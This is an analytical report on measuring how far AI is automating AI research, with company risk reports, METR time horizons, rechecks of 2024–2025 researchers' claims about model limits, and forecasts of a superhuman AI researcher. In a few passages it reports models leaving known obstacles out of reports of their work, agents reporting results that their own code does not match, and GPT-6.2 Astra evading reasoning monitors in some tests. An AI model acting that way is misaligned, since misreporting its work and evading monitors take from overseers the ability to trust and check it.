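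Anthropic's August risk report is the strongest evidence that the missing details matter. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it said a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." The public statement was close to the central estimate, but readers couldn't have known how close the company was to a twofold speed-up.

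METR's independence is also open to question, because it receives free access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. It takes no payment from them and relies on donations, according to KSL. It published its disagreement with the August report, so this arrangement does not seem to have kept it quiet.

### Measures of work actually done

Test scores show what models can do when someone gives them a problem, but not how much of a company's research AI actually does. In its November report, OpenAI sorts its evidence into the resources that go into research, the research process itself, and the resulting improvement in models.

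Resource use has grown fastest. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent usage came to $2,400 at list prices, up 62% from September, and the heaviest tenth of users reached $23,000 or more. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that agents' running time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days, and that by mid-October over two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

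An elevenfold rise in running time doesn't mean research is 11 times as fast, because an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. Over roughly the same months, agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks only doubled. OpenAI had warned in its September report that overall progress would probably not keep up with figures like these.

OpenAI estimates, on its own version of the ECI, that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The ratio of about 1.2 is only a rough sign of acceleration because the estimates are based on different data and periods, but it is far below the 1.9 at Anthropic.

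Anthropic's prototype index attempts to measure AI's share of the research itself, rather than the resources used or the results. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), signed by AISI's directors, reported the index's figures to the British government. It is dated November 29, and the government published it the next day. According to Inc. Russia's summary, the letter states that Claude led 26% of the research in August and that AI was substantially involved in more than 90%.

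These are Anthropic's own figures, so the letter is not a second measurement, and AISI says that much of the data comes from developers' own estimates. The letter does add AISI's own judgment. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI believes that AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months," though it remains highly uncertain about what will follow.

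The share of research done by AI depends heavily on what counts as AI doing the work. In August 2026, AI was substantially involved in over 90% of Anthropic's research and led 26% of it, but did none of it without supervision. The headline "AI now does 26% of Anthropic's research" would leave out that people supervised all of those tasks.

Two dates are also too few to establish a trend. Suppose the share was exactly 1% in February and 26% in August. If it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of a new technology often does, it will reach about 92% by then. A third measurement would help distinguish between these, as long as Anthropic hasn't changed how it classifies tasks.

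These shares don't measure who had the ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers about the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to iXBT, those who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them, though models had helped carry them out. Some who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage, said they had developed certain solutions together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. These are a few people's recollections, but if researchers answer the same question differently next year, that change will be better evidence about research judgment than any change in running time.

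### Metrics that companies could report

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics to fill such gaps. They argue that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out work such as choosing research ideas. Benchmarks also can't show whether people still check the results properly. These are some of the proposals:

| Metric | What a change could show |
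|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people have moved from writing code to checking AI's work, or have stopped checking it |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether companies are spending more on computing and less on people |
| Researcher headcount and distribution of compute | Whether a company needs fewer people for the same research, and what it uses its chips for |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI now helps to decide matters such as what to train or release |
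| Reviews of past oversight | How many of AI's mistakes got past the people who were supposed to catch them |
| Staff surveys and controlled trials | Whether AI speeds up safety research as much as research on capabilities |

OpenAI's spending figures give a crude version of the capital share. In September, its researchers' use of agents cost about twice as much as their pay, excluding stock, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the AISI letter. Agents would then make up about two-thirds of the combined cost. This estimate uses the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are probably higher than its own costs, and leaves out stock and the computing power for experiments, so the level means little. A change in it could still be informative.

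No single metric tracks automation well, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using several together. For instance, if AI makes more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more faults in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry totals. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources, but they need the companies' cooperation for the other metrics.

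The table below compares the series that exist today.

| Method | What it measures | How often it changes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | The length of well-defined software task that a model completes half the time | When METR tests important new models; it changed the tasks in January and November 2026 | Few long tasks, wide error ranges, and results that depend on how testers score cheating |
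| Epoch Capabilities Index | General ability across many benchmarks | Epoch AI updates it periodically as new results come in | It hides differences between abilities and favors checkable tasks |
| Anthropic's version of the index | The same, with internal benchmarks and unreleased models | When Anthropic documents a new model | Outsiders can't check the scores, and the speed-up depends on the earlier period chosen |
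| METR's assessment of Anthropic | How fast one company's models improve, and how much of that is due to AI | Once so far | Most of the best evidence is missing from the public version |
| OpenAI's task success rates | How often agents finish real research tasks | Reports in September and November 2026 | Staff may change which tasks they give to agents |
| Share of research that Claude leads | How much of Anthropic's work AI does under supervision | Figures for February and August 2026 | The share depends on definitions and on what staff write down |
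| Agents' running time and cost | How much researchers use AI | Monthly figures in OpenAI's reports | Both can rise without faster progress |

A forecaster with little time should follow the time horizon, because it has a long record, and OpenAI's success rates, because they come from real work. If the horizon keeps doubling while the success rates stay flat, models are probably improving faster on tests than on real work.

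### Why outsiders see the boundary late

All the public series share a weakness because companies use their best models before anyone else can. AISI warns in its letter that this can go on for months, and that some models may never be released. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic rose from 1.7 to 1.9 times when METR included the newest unreleased models.

A delay in seeing new models matters more when progress is fast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a company's internal model that is three months ahead of the public one has a horizon about 1.8 times as long. With a six-month lead, the horizon is more than three times as long.

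A change in the pace of progress is even harder to detect than a change in the level, because the new pace has to last for a while before it stands out from the noise. Suppose progress doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year. After three months, scores will be only 3.5 points above the old trend, which is within the error range for a model such as Gemini 3 Pro. If the company then waits three more months to release its models, outsiders will see the first uncertain sign of the change about half a year after it happened.

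Even after a model is released, outsiders may not see all it can do. The heaviest users at OpenAI use $23,000 worth of agents a day at list prices, which few people outside an AI company can afford. A model that fails at a long task on an ordinary budget may succeed for someone who can run 16 copies and keep the best result.

Some outsiders get earlier access. METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. Such assessments are the closest thing to an early warning, but they come out only after the evaluators finish and the companies decide what to remove. Between assessments, a forecaster can record two dates for each measurement, one for the best public model and one for the best model anyone has credibly described, and treat the gap as the minimum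 time by which public models trail the best existing ones.

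## Checking what researchers said models could not do in 2024 and 2025

The eight statements below come from the interview studies of 2024 and 2025, which are now old enough to recheck. Three are from Owen's interviews and five from those by Field and colleagues. Each gets one of the four verdicts as of December 2026. All eight are impressions or estimates rather than test results.

Owen published the full account of his interviews, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), on August 27, 2024, but does not say when they took place. They therefore date from that August at the latest, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a leading public model. Some interviewees may have been thinking of an older system, since the only model they name in the quoted passages about limits is GPT-4, released in March 2023.

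Field and colleagues held their interviews in August and September 2025, when the leading public model was GPT-5. Participants at AI companies may have known of better unreleased models. In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced that unreleased models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Owen's interviewees named five limits that stood in the way of automation. He recorded how many of those who raised each one expected it to ease substantially within five years.

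| Limit | Raised by | Of these, expected substantial improvement by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 of 8 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | 4 of 8 | 2 |
| Making use of long documents and large codebases | 3 of 8 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | 2 of 8 | None |
| Novelty | 2 of 8 | None |

### Running an experiment and reporting the result

One of Owen's interviewees gave an example of the reliability problem. If you ask an agent to implement and test a method from a paper and it reports that the method didn't work, you can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. You then have to check the work yourself, which may take as long as doing it.

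The best recent evidence comes from *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), which gave six models seven new papers on language processing in October. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, once alone and once as a team of copies. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then tried to run each experiment with one GPU and at most 45 minutes. If one gave up or ran out of time, the other tried. When Kanke reran the code on a fresh machine, 412 of the 415 experiments finished without an error and produced a number. Three models then audited the results and judged that most of the experiments followed the plan and used a valid method.

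The rise in CORE-Bench scores, from about 20% when the benchmark came out to 95% for Opus 4.5, supports the same conclusion. So the 2024 complaint was probably accurate at the time and is now mostly out of date for short, well-defined experiments.

Trusting the agent's account is harder. Kanke cites studies in which agents reported results that did not match their own code, and two of the three auditors in *rTaste* were the same models that had carried out the experiments. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's documentation, according to which both of those models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report their work. The verdict is only partly overturned, because the code now nearly always runs but a researcher still can't take the report on trust.

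### Debugging

Owen showed his interviewees a test in which an agent had to fix a timing error in code that uses CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips. He described his sample tests as too hard for systems at the time. One interviewee said debugging took about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails.

Others wanted a harder test. One pointed out that the worst bugs produce no error message. The code runs but gives wrong numbers, with no sign of where the mistake is.

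Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Owen's test, so the evidence is indirect. An agent that gets 412 of 415 experiments to run must be able to fix most of its own visible errors. But GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's documentation. That finding includes a human comparison, which many reported limits lack, but no success rate.

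The debugging result also dates from September. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly available model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so the result is already due for a recheck. Until then, the verdict is that the original claim is partly overturned but still holds for hard bugs.

### Making a score go up without instructions

Another interviewee gave an example of open-ended planning. A model scores 75% on some test, the team needs 80%, and the agent has to work out what to change when there is no bug to find.

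Anthropic has run something very close to this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Chan and colleagues cite a similar success from April, when AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had.

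Each of these problems came with a score, and the models were small. The interviewee was talking about work on a company's main model, where an experiment can be very expensive and a gain at small scale may disappear at large scale. METR's view, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarized it in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can't check that, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The reported limit is therefore partly overturned. It no longer holds at small scale, and METR's judgment is the best evidence available at full scale.

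### Forty hours and 10,000 lines

The company researcher thought a 40-hour time horizon was perhaps five doublings away, at four months each, which meant models would reach it in about April 2027. GPT-6 Astra, which METR estimated at about 40 hours, came out seven months earlier, in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5.

The researcher started from too low a figure and assumed too slow a pace, and each error explains about half of the seven-month difference. Five doublings short of 40 hours is 1.25 hours, but METR had put GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes. From there, 40 hours is only 4.1 doublings away, which would take 16.5 months at the researcher's rate, so starting too low accounts for 3.5 months. Those doublings took 13 months, or about three months each, and this faster pace accounts for the other 3.5. METR changed its tasks in between, so this split is rough.

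The researcher specified a 50% success rate, so the milestone has been passed. That overturns the reported limit, although they never claimed it would last. Someone who wants to hand over a week's work without checking it would need a different milestone, and Metavert recommends the 80% horizon.

A professor in China suggested a milestone that sounds just as definite. The professor said that a model that could write 10,000 lines of code "and they are all correct" could rewrite most of PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build models. Kanke's experiments and the share of code that AI writes at Anthropic suggest that models can now write that much code. Whether it is all correct is much harder to judge. To have even odds of getting all 10,000 lines right, a programmer could average no more than one mistake in about 14,400 lines. Human programmers rarely manage that, which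 is why companies test and review code.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% of them came with proofs written as code for the proof checker Lean (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, but the theorem proved may not be the one the author intended.

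Ordinary software has no such checker. When METR asked maintainers to review AI fixes that had passed automatic tests, they would have rejected about half, even after adjusting for how strict they were with human work. The verdict is therefore partly overturned, because the professor's milestone is met for some code that a program can verify. Whether it is met for other code can't be judged without first choosing a pass mark.

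### Ranking answers and judging ideas

The same company researcher who talked about 40 hours described a threshold that AI must reach before it can improve itself: "Can it rank its own answers?" The researcher said that models could not do that until fairly recently. This was a limit that models had already overcome, at least in what the researcher called a toy version of the problem, but a forecaster skimming the paper could easily record it as a limit of 2025 models. The failure dates from some unknown time before the interview.

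The researcher also expected human time to stop holding research back once models crossed this threshold. A year later, that hasn't happened. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. Either the toy version was too easy to count as crossing the threshold, or ranking answers was not the only obstacle.

*rTaste* included a harder version. Before any experiment ran, each model ranked its five proposals and estimated each one's chance of meeting a target the model had set. The auditors later ranked the same five by research value. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the auditors' favorite more often than the one time in five expected by chance, but Kanke found no evidence that the models' rankings did better than picking whichever proposal the model had written down first.

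The ranking may add nothing because the model tends to think of its best idea first, in which case the order in which it lists its ideas already reflects its judgment. The model's forecasts beat a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans did about as well. Reading the code and searching the literature had therefore not measurably improved the model's judgment.

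Kanke's yardstick was also the opinion of other models. The verdict on ranking is partly overturned, and it is close to the line.

A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models improve on a benchmark for evaluating research ideas, especially in an area they had not been trained on. *TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, is such a benchmark. A model chooses the better of two AI safety proposals 92 times, and its score is how often it agrees with experts. The best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

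With 92 pairs, coin flips would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model's 60% is at the edge of that range, so the apparent decline from August to November may be noise. The human estimate of 77% (about 71 pairs) is far above that range. *TASTE* is therefore good evidence that models were worse than experts at this task, and it gives no sign that they are catching up.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents propose the same research that people go on to publish. Because a proposal nobody pursued could still be good, its developers also asked experts to judge proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts considered the AI proposals that matched no later paper less feasible and less likely to succeed than comparable human papers. This comparison may slightly favor people, since the human papers describe projects that somebody finished.

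The benchmark the researcher asked for exists and shows no clear improvement, so the limit still holds. Chan and colleagues write that in some situations AI systems predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work, but the study they cite, *Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models*, dates from June 2025, two months before the first interviews, so it can't count as progress since then. It also compared predictions with the results of experiments, whereas *TASTE* compares choices with expert opinion.

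### Ideas that change a field

The PhD student who doubted that language models could produce field-changing ideas still expected AI to reach the research milestones he was watching for within one or two years, so by September 2027 at the latest. Field and colleagues quote these milestones in the study's appendix. One was an AI that proposes a new approach to post-training (the later stages of training a model) and shows that it works on models with about 30 billion parameters. Another was an AI that finds a way to make pre-training significantly more efficient.

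Most ideas from current models are not of that kind. In *rTaste*, 66% of the completed experiments built on the paper the model had been given, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. About 44% of all proposals also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written separately. On one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same check. Some models were much more original than others. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that were neither obvious nor checks of the paper.

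An idea's originality is also easy to overrate before anyone tests it. Kanke describes a study in which experts in a blind review rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence on the other side. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and it made progress on roughly 9% of them. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was written with Claude and checked in Lean. Work like this surely takes new ideas, but mathematicians had known for over a century that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. The student was talking about ideas whose importance nobody can see in advance, and by his own argument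 nobody could recognize such an idea from 2026 until years later.

The problem with his narrower milestones is different, because only the companies have the evidence. Some of OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited Codex with important ideas for recent models, but outsiders can't tell how much those ideas helped. A company could settle this by showing a reviewer a list of its main training improvements, the gain from each, and who or what proposed it. METR has already seen Anthropic's records of which employees contributed which gains. For now, outsiders can't test this limit.

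### Field's own recheck

In August 2026, Field wrote that some of the milestones his interviewees had suggested had been passed "since the interviews." He gave three examples: models that match top human performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, an "AI Scientist" from the Japanese company Sakana that had produced peer-reviewed workshop papers, and a setup built by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which an agent repeatedly changes a model's code, trains it and decides whether to keep the change.

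Two of the three came before the interviews. The Olympiad took place in July 2025, and both companies announced their results that month, although the interview paper gives the date as August. The company researcher quoted above cited the "recent" Olympiad results as evidence of how good models had become. Field may have had the 2026 contest in mind, but models had already reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

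Sakana announced in March 2025 that reviewers for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, had accepted a paper its system had written. This milestone is easy to misdate because the full account appeared in the journal *Nature* only in March 2026, and Chan and colleagues cite that version. The journal's date would put the milestone half a year after the interviews, but it happened five months before them.

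Karpathy's setup, which Field calls recent, does seem to be new. A forecaster who took the list at face value would count three milestones in the year after the interviews instead of one, and would overestimate how fast models were reaching them. The person who ran the interviews made this mistake. Recording the date of the event separately from the dates of the interview and any later publication avoids it.

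The interview paper contains other milestones that Field did not recheck, and they are in varying states:

- **Companies using very advanced systems only internally.** A forecasting researcher would take this as a sign of rapid progress. It has happened, since Anthropic alone finished three unreleased models between July and October.
- **Making AI researchers ten times as productive.** By the word of Anthropic's staff, who reported 12 times on average, it has happened. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, and it estimated that the company's benchmark scores were growing at only about 1.9 times their earlier rate.
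- **An AI that trains a seven-billion-parameter model by itself.** Karpathy's agent does this kind of work, but Field doesn't give the size of its model, so the milestone remains open.
- **Models that no longer reason in readable text.** This has not happened, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests.

### A practitioner who changed his estimate

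*My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 blog post, dates its figures more clearly. According to the post, AI had made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of writing. It attributes this to better models, better tools, and people learning which work to give to AI.

Then Anthropic announced Mythos, and the author's views changed again. He left the post as it was and added a note at the top saying that it came out before the announcement, with a link to his newer views. Readers can therefore see his estimates for January and for the date of the post, followed by the revision. Editing the numbers would have erased the earlier estimate and hidden how fast his views were changing.

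### Whether checkable limits fell faster

Five of the eight limits concern work with results that someone can check: running experiments, debugging, raising a score, writing correct code and finishing long software tasks. Models have at least partly overcome all five, but only one of the other three, which concern work that depends on judgment.

That fits how companies train models, since a model can practice on problems with checkable answers. It also fits Owen's table. His interviewees were least hopeful about deep reasoning, and one thought GPT-4's reasoning was too shallow for designing good low-level code and believed that whatever models were missing would also unlock mathematics. Two years later a model was solving hundreds of open problems, while *TASTE* scores stayed near chance. Another participant in the 2025 study called this unevenness "spikiness" and thought that AI might speed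 up sharply once it faded.

Eight cases can't prove the pattern, though. Two of the eight limits have not fallen even partly. If those two had been picked at random, the chance that both were judgment limits would be 3 in 28, or about 11%. That figure depends on one close call. If the verdict on ranking answers were "still holds," the chance would drop to 1 in 56, or under 2%. The eight verdicts are also not independent, because much of the evidence comes from a few models and one study, *rTaste*.

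The evidence is also biased toward checkable skills. When a model gains one, a benchmark shows it within weeks, but if models had acquired good research judgment last summer, few published results would show it yet. Part of the difference between progress on checkable skills and progress on research judgment may therefore be how quickly people notice it.

Models were good at predicting which ideas would work when the answer came from an experiment, but bad at it when the answer came from expert opinion. Their limit may therefore be whether there is an answer to learn from, rather than judgment itself. If so, their research judgment could improve quickly once companies have agents run enough experiments to supply the answers. Kanke has already published the forecasts and outcomes for all 415 of his experiments.

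The table lists the five checkable limits before the three that depend on judgment.

| Statement | Speaker | As-of date | Leading public model then | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can't trust an agent to implement a method and report back | AI researcher (Owen) | August 2024 or earlier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 412 of 415 small experiments ran (Kanke), but newer models leave obstacles out of their reports | Partly overturned |
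| Debugging research code is too hard for AI | Owen's test and his interviewees' comments | August 2024 or earlier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agents fix most visible errors; GPT-6 Astra fails some tasks that researchers can complete (Chan and colleagues) | Partly overturned |
| Raising a score by any means is hard to automate | AI researcher (Owen) | August 2024 or earlier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agents beat the ideas of 28 researchers on small models; AI can't yet make the main contributions to training alone | Partly overturned |
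| Writing 10,000 lines, all correct, would be a milestone | Professor in China (Field and colleagues) | August–September 2025 | GPT-5 | Computer-checked proofs meet the standard; for ordinary code nobody has set a pass mark | Partly overturned |
| A 40-hour time horizon is perhaps five doublings away | Company researcher (Field and colleagues) | August–September 2025 | GPT-5 | METR put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, some seven months early | Overturned |
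| Models could not rank their own answers until recently | Company researcher (Field and colleagues) | Some time before August–September 2025 | Unknown | Models rank their own experiments better than chance, but no better than the order they wrote them in | Partly overturned |
| Models that got better at evaluating ideas would be a milestone | Researcher at a large technology company (Field and colleagues) | August–September 2025 | GPT-5 | 60% agreement with experts on *TASTE* in August, near chance for newer models in November | Still holds |
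| Language models can't produce field-changing ideas | PhD student (Field and colleagues) | August–September 2025 | GPT-5 | Solved problems in mathematics, few new directions in *rTaste*, and company evidence that outsiders can't see | Cannot be tested from outside |

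## Using rechecked reports in a forecast

The result of rechecking an old claim about a model's limit matters to a forecast only if the forecast depends on that limit. How much it matters depends on three probabilities: that the limit still blocks automation, that automation happens by a given date if it does, and that automation happens by that date if it doesn't.

### From a verdict to a probability

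The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster is estimating the chance that AI will have automated AI research by the end of 2028, and thinks that weak research judgment might prevent it. They give an 80% chance that this weakness still blocks automation. If it does, they see a 5% chance of automation by the end of 2028, because the weakness could be fixed within two years. If it doesn't, they see a 50% chance, because a shortage of compute or data could still prevent automation. The forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%.

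Then a newer model passes a test of research judgment, and the forecaster lowers the 80% to 30%. The forecast becomes 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 50% = 36.5%, or about 37%.

Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance that a reported limit still blocks automation, and a current model then passes a test for that limit. Lowering the 80% to zero would usually be a mistake, because the test may use small problems when the real work is large, or the model may have seen the answers. Assume that a model that has overcome the limit would pass 90% of the time, and one that hasn't would pass 10% of the time. Before the test, there is an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1) that the limit still holds and the model passes anyway, and an 18% chance (0.2 × 0.9) that the limit is gone and the model passes. After a pass, the chance that the limit still holds is 8/26, or 31%.

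Passing an easier test changes the forecast less. If a model that still had the limit would pass 30% of the time, the 80% would fall only to 57%, and the forecast would rise to about 24%. Repeating a similar test adds little, since a model that passed the first time despite the limit would probably pass again for the same reason. Passing a different and equally demanding test, such as a research project at full scale, could lower the 31% to about 5%. Even then, the forecast would stay just below 50% because the other obstacles remain.

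A failed test should also change the forecast. With the 90% and 10% pass rates, a failure would raise the 80% to 97% and cut the forecast to about 6%. The forecaster expected a pass 26% of the time, so the average forecast after the test is 0.26 × 36% + 0.74 × 6%, or about 14%, the same as the original forecast. The average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, always equals the current one, so a forecaster who is sure that a recheck will raise the forecast should already have raised it.

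It helps to decide on these numbers before the test, so that the result can't influence them. Eight experts and ten superforecasters did this in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), and the two groups reacted very differently to the same hypothetical result. People can therefore agree on a result and still disagree about what it implies.

### Why the AI Futures Project changed its dates

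The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, and it publishes its reasons. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its December 2025 update, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, in large part because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group gave four main reasons:

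- It switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which showed a faster trend.
- It added new models, including Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower this to one year.

A rough calculation shows how much the last two reasons matter. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes. At 2,000 hours per working year, a three-year horizon is 12.3 doublings away, or 68 months at the old rate, and a one-year horizon is 10.7 doublings away, or 43 months at the new rate. About three-quarters of the 25-month difference comes from the shorter doubling time. Forty-three months from February 2026 is September 2029, over a year later than Kokotajlo's median, so he must expect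 the trend to speed up.

By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred a different measure, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they assume that the part above 1 keeps doubling. Kokotajlo guessed that the current speed-up was 2, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so his guesses imply an automated coder in about May 2028.

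This method depends heavily on self-reports. Anthropic's staff estimated their coding speed-up at 4 times. Using 4 instead of Kokotajlo's 2 brings the date forward by about eight months, to September 2027. He chose 2 because he thought the staff were probably overestimating, and because he gave weight to lower estimates, including those from METR's trials.

### From METR's estimate to a date

The November change was larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Adding AI's share of the increase to the old pace gives the group's figure of 1.7 times that pace.

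The group's model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how quickly AI's research judgment improves. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those simulations, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

They also tried simpler methods, which gave later dates:

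| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

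All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

The February date deserves the least trust. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. When something that unlikely seems to happen, it may really have happened, the measurement may be too high, or the model may be wrong. Keeping the matching simulations assumes that it really happened. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions, and they warned that they had written the update quickly. At 1.3 times, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at about 1.24 times, which is much less unlikely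 under the model.

In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher in September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Lifland's co-author Brendan Halstead cites in the August update, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. On *TASTE*, where the answers come from expert opinion, newer models scored near chance. A forecaster who thinks *TASTE* is closer to real research should expect a later date than February.

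Assuming no slowdown also changes the forecast. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 20%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Mowshowitz's figure of somewhat under 50% may include the possibility of a slowdown, in which case he and the AI Futures Project disagree less than they seem to.

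### How far to trust the November evidence

Outsiders can't check most of what METR relied on. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the public version lacks the evidence for METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration. One skeptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the report "is missing too much." The magazine also notes that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

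One reply is that Anthropic removed the details because they could help competitors go faster, a concern that would make little sense if nothing important were happening. METR's staff saw the removed evidence and still reached their conclusion. That is a reason to take the estimate seriously, but a forecaster who can't see the evidence should keep a wider range of dates than METR's staff might.

The researcher Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR, then changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the faster progress, but not the compute used for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli expects that it did grow faster than usual, because a company whose researchers become more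 productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates of their own speed. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, this implies that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He thinks the true effect is a little larger.

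The OpenAI answers are hypothetical and come from a company whose measured progress sped up much less, so they can't show that Anthropic's estimate is wrong. The faster pace would be real even if extra compute caused it. Extending the trend in research judgment in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without assuming any further help from automation. But the cause affects how long the pace can last, since a company can't increase its experiment compute faster than usual forever.

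Tadepalli's other point is about the milestone. METR studied AI research, so its findings are weak evidence on whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything. If you doubt that step because other fields lack data, METR's report gives you no reason to stop doubting it.

In November, Mowshowitz wrote that "you should have made a lot of these updates months ago," because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration in public. As in the test example, anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' statements should already have made most of the change. But the companies have a stake in the answer and METR could have found less acceleration, so some change when METR published was reasonable.

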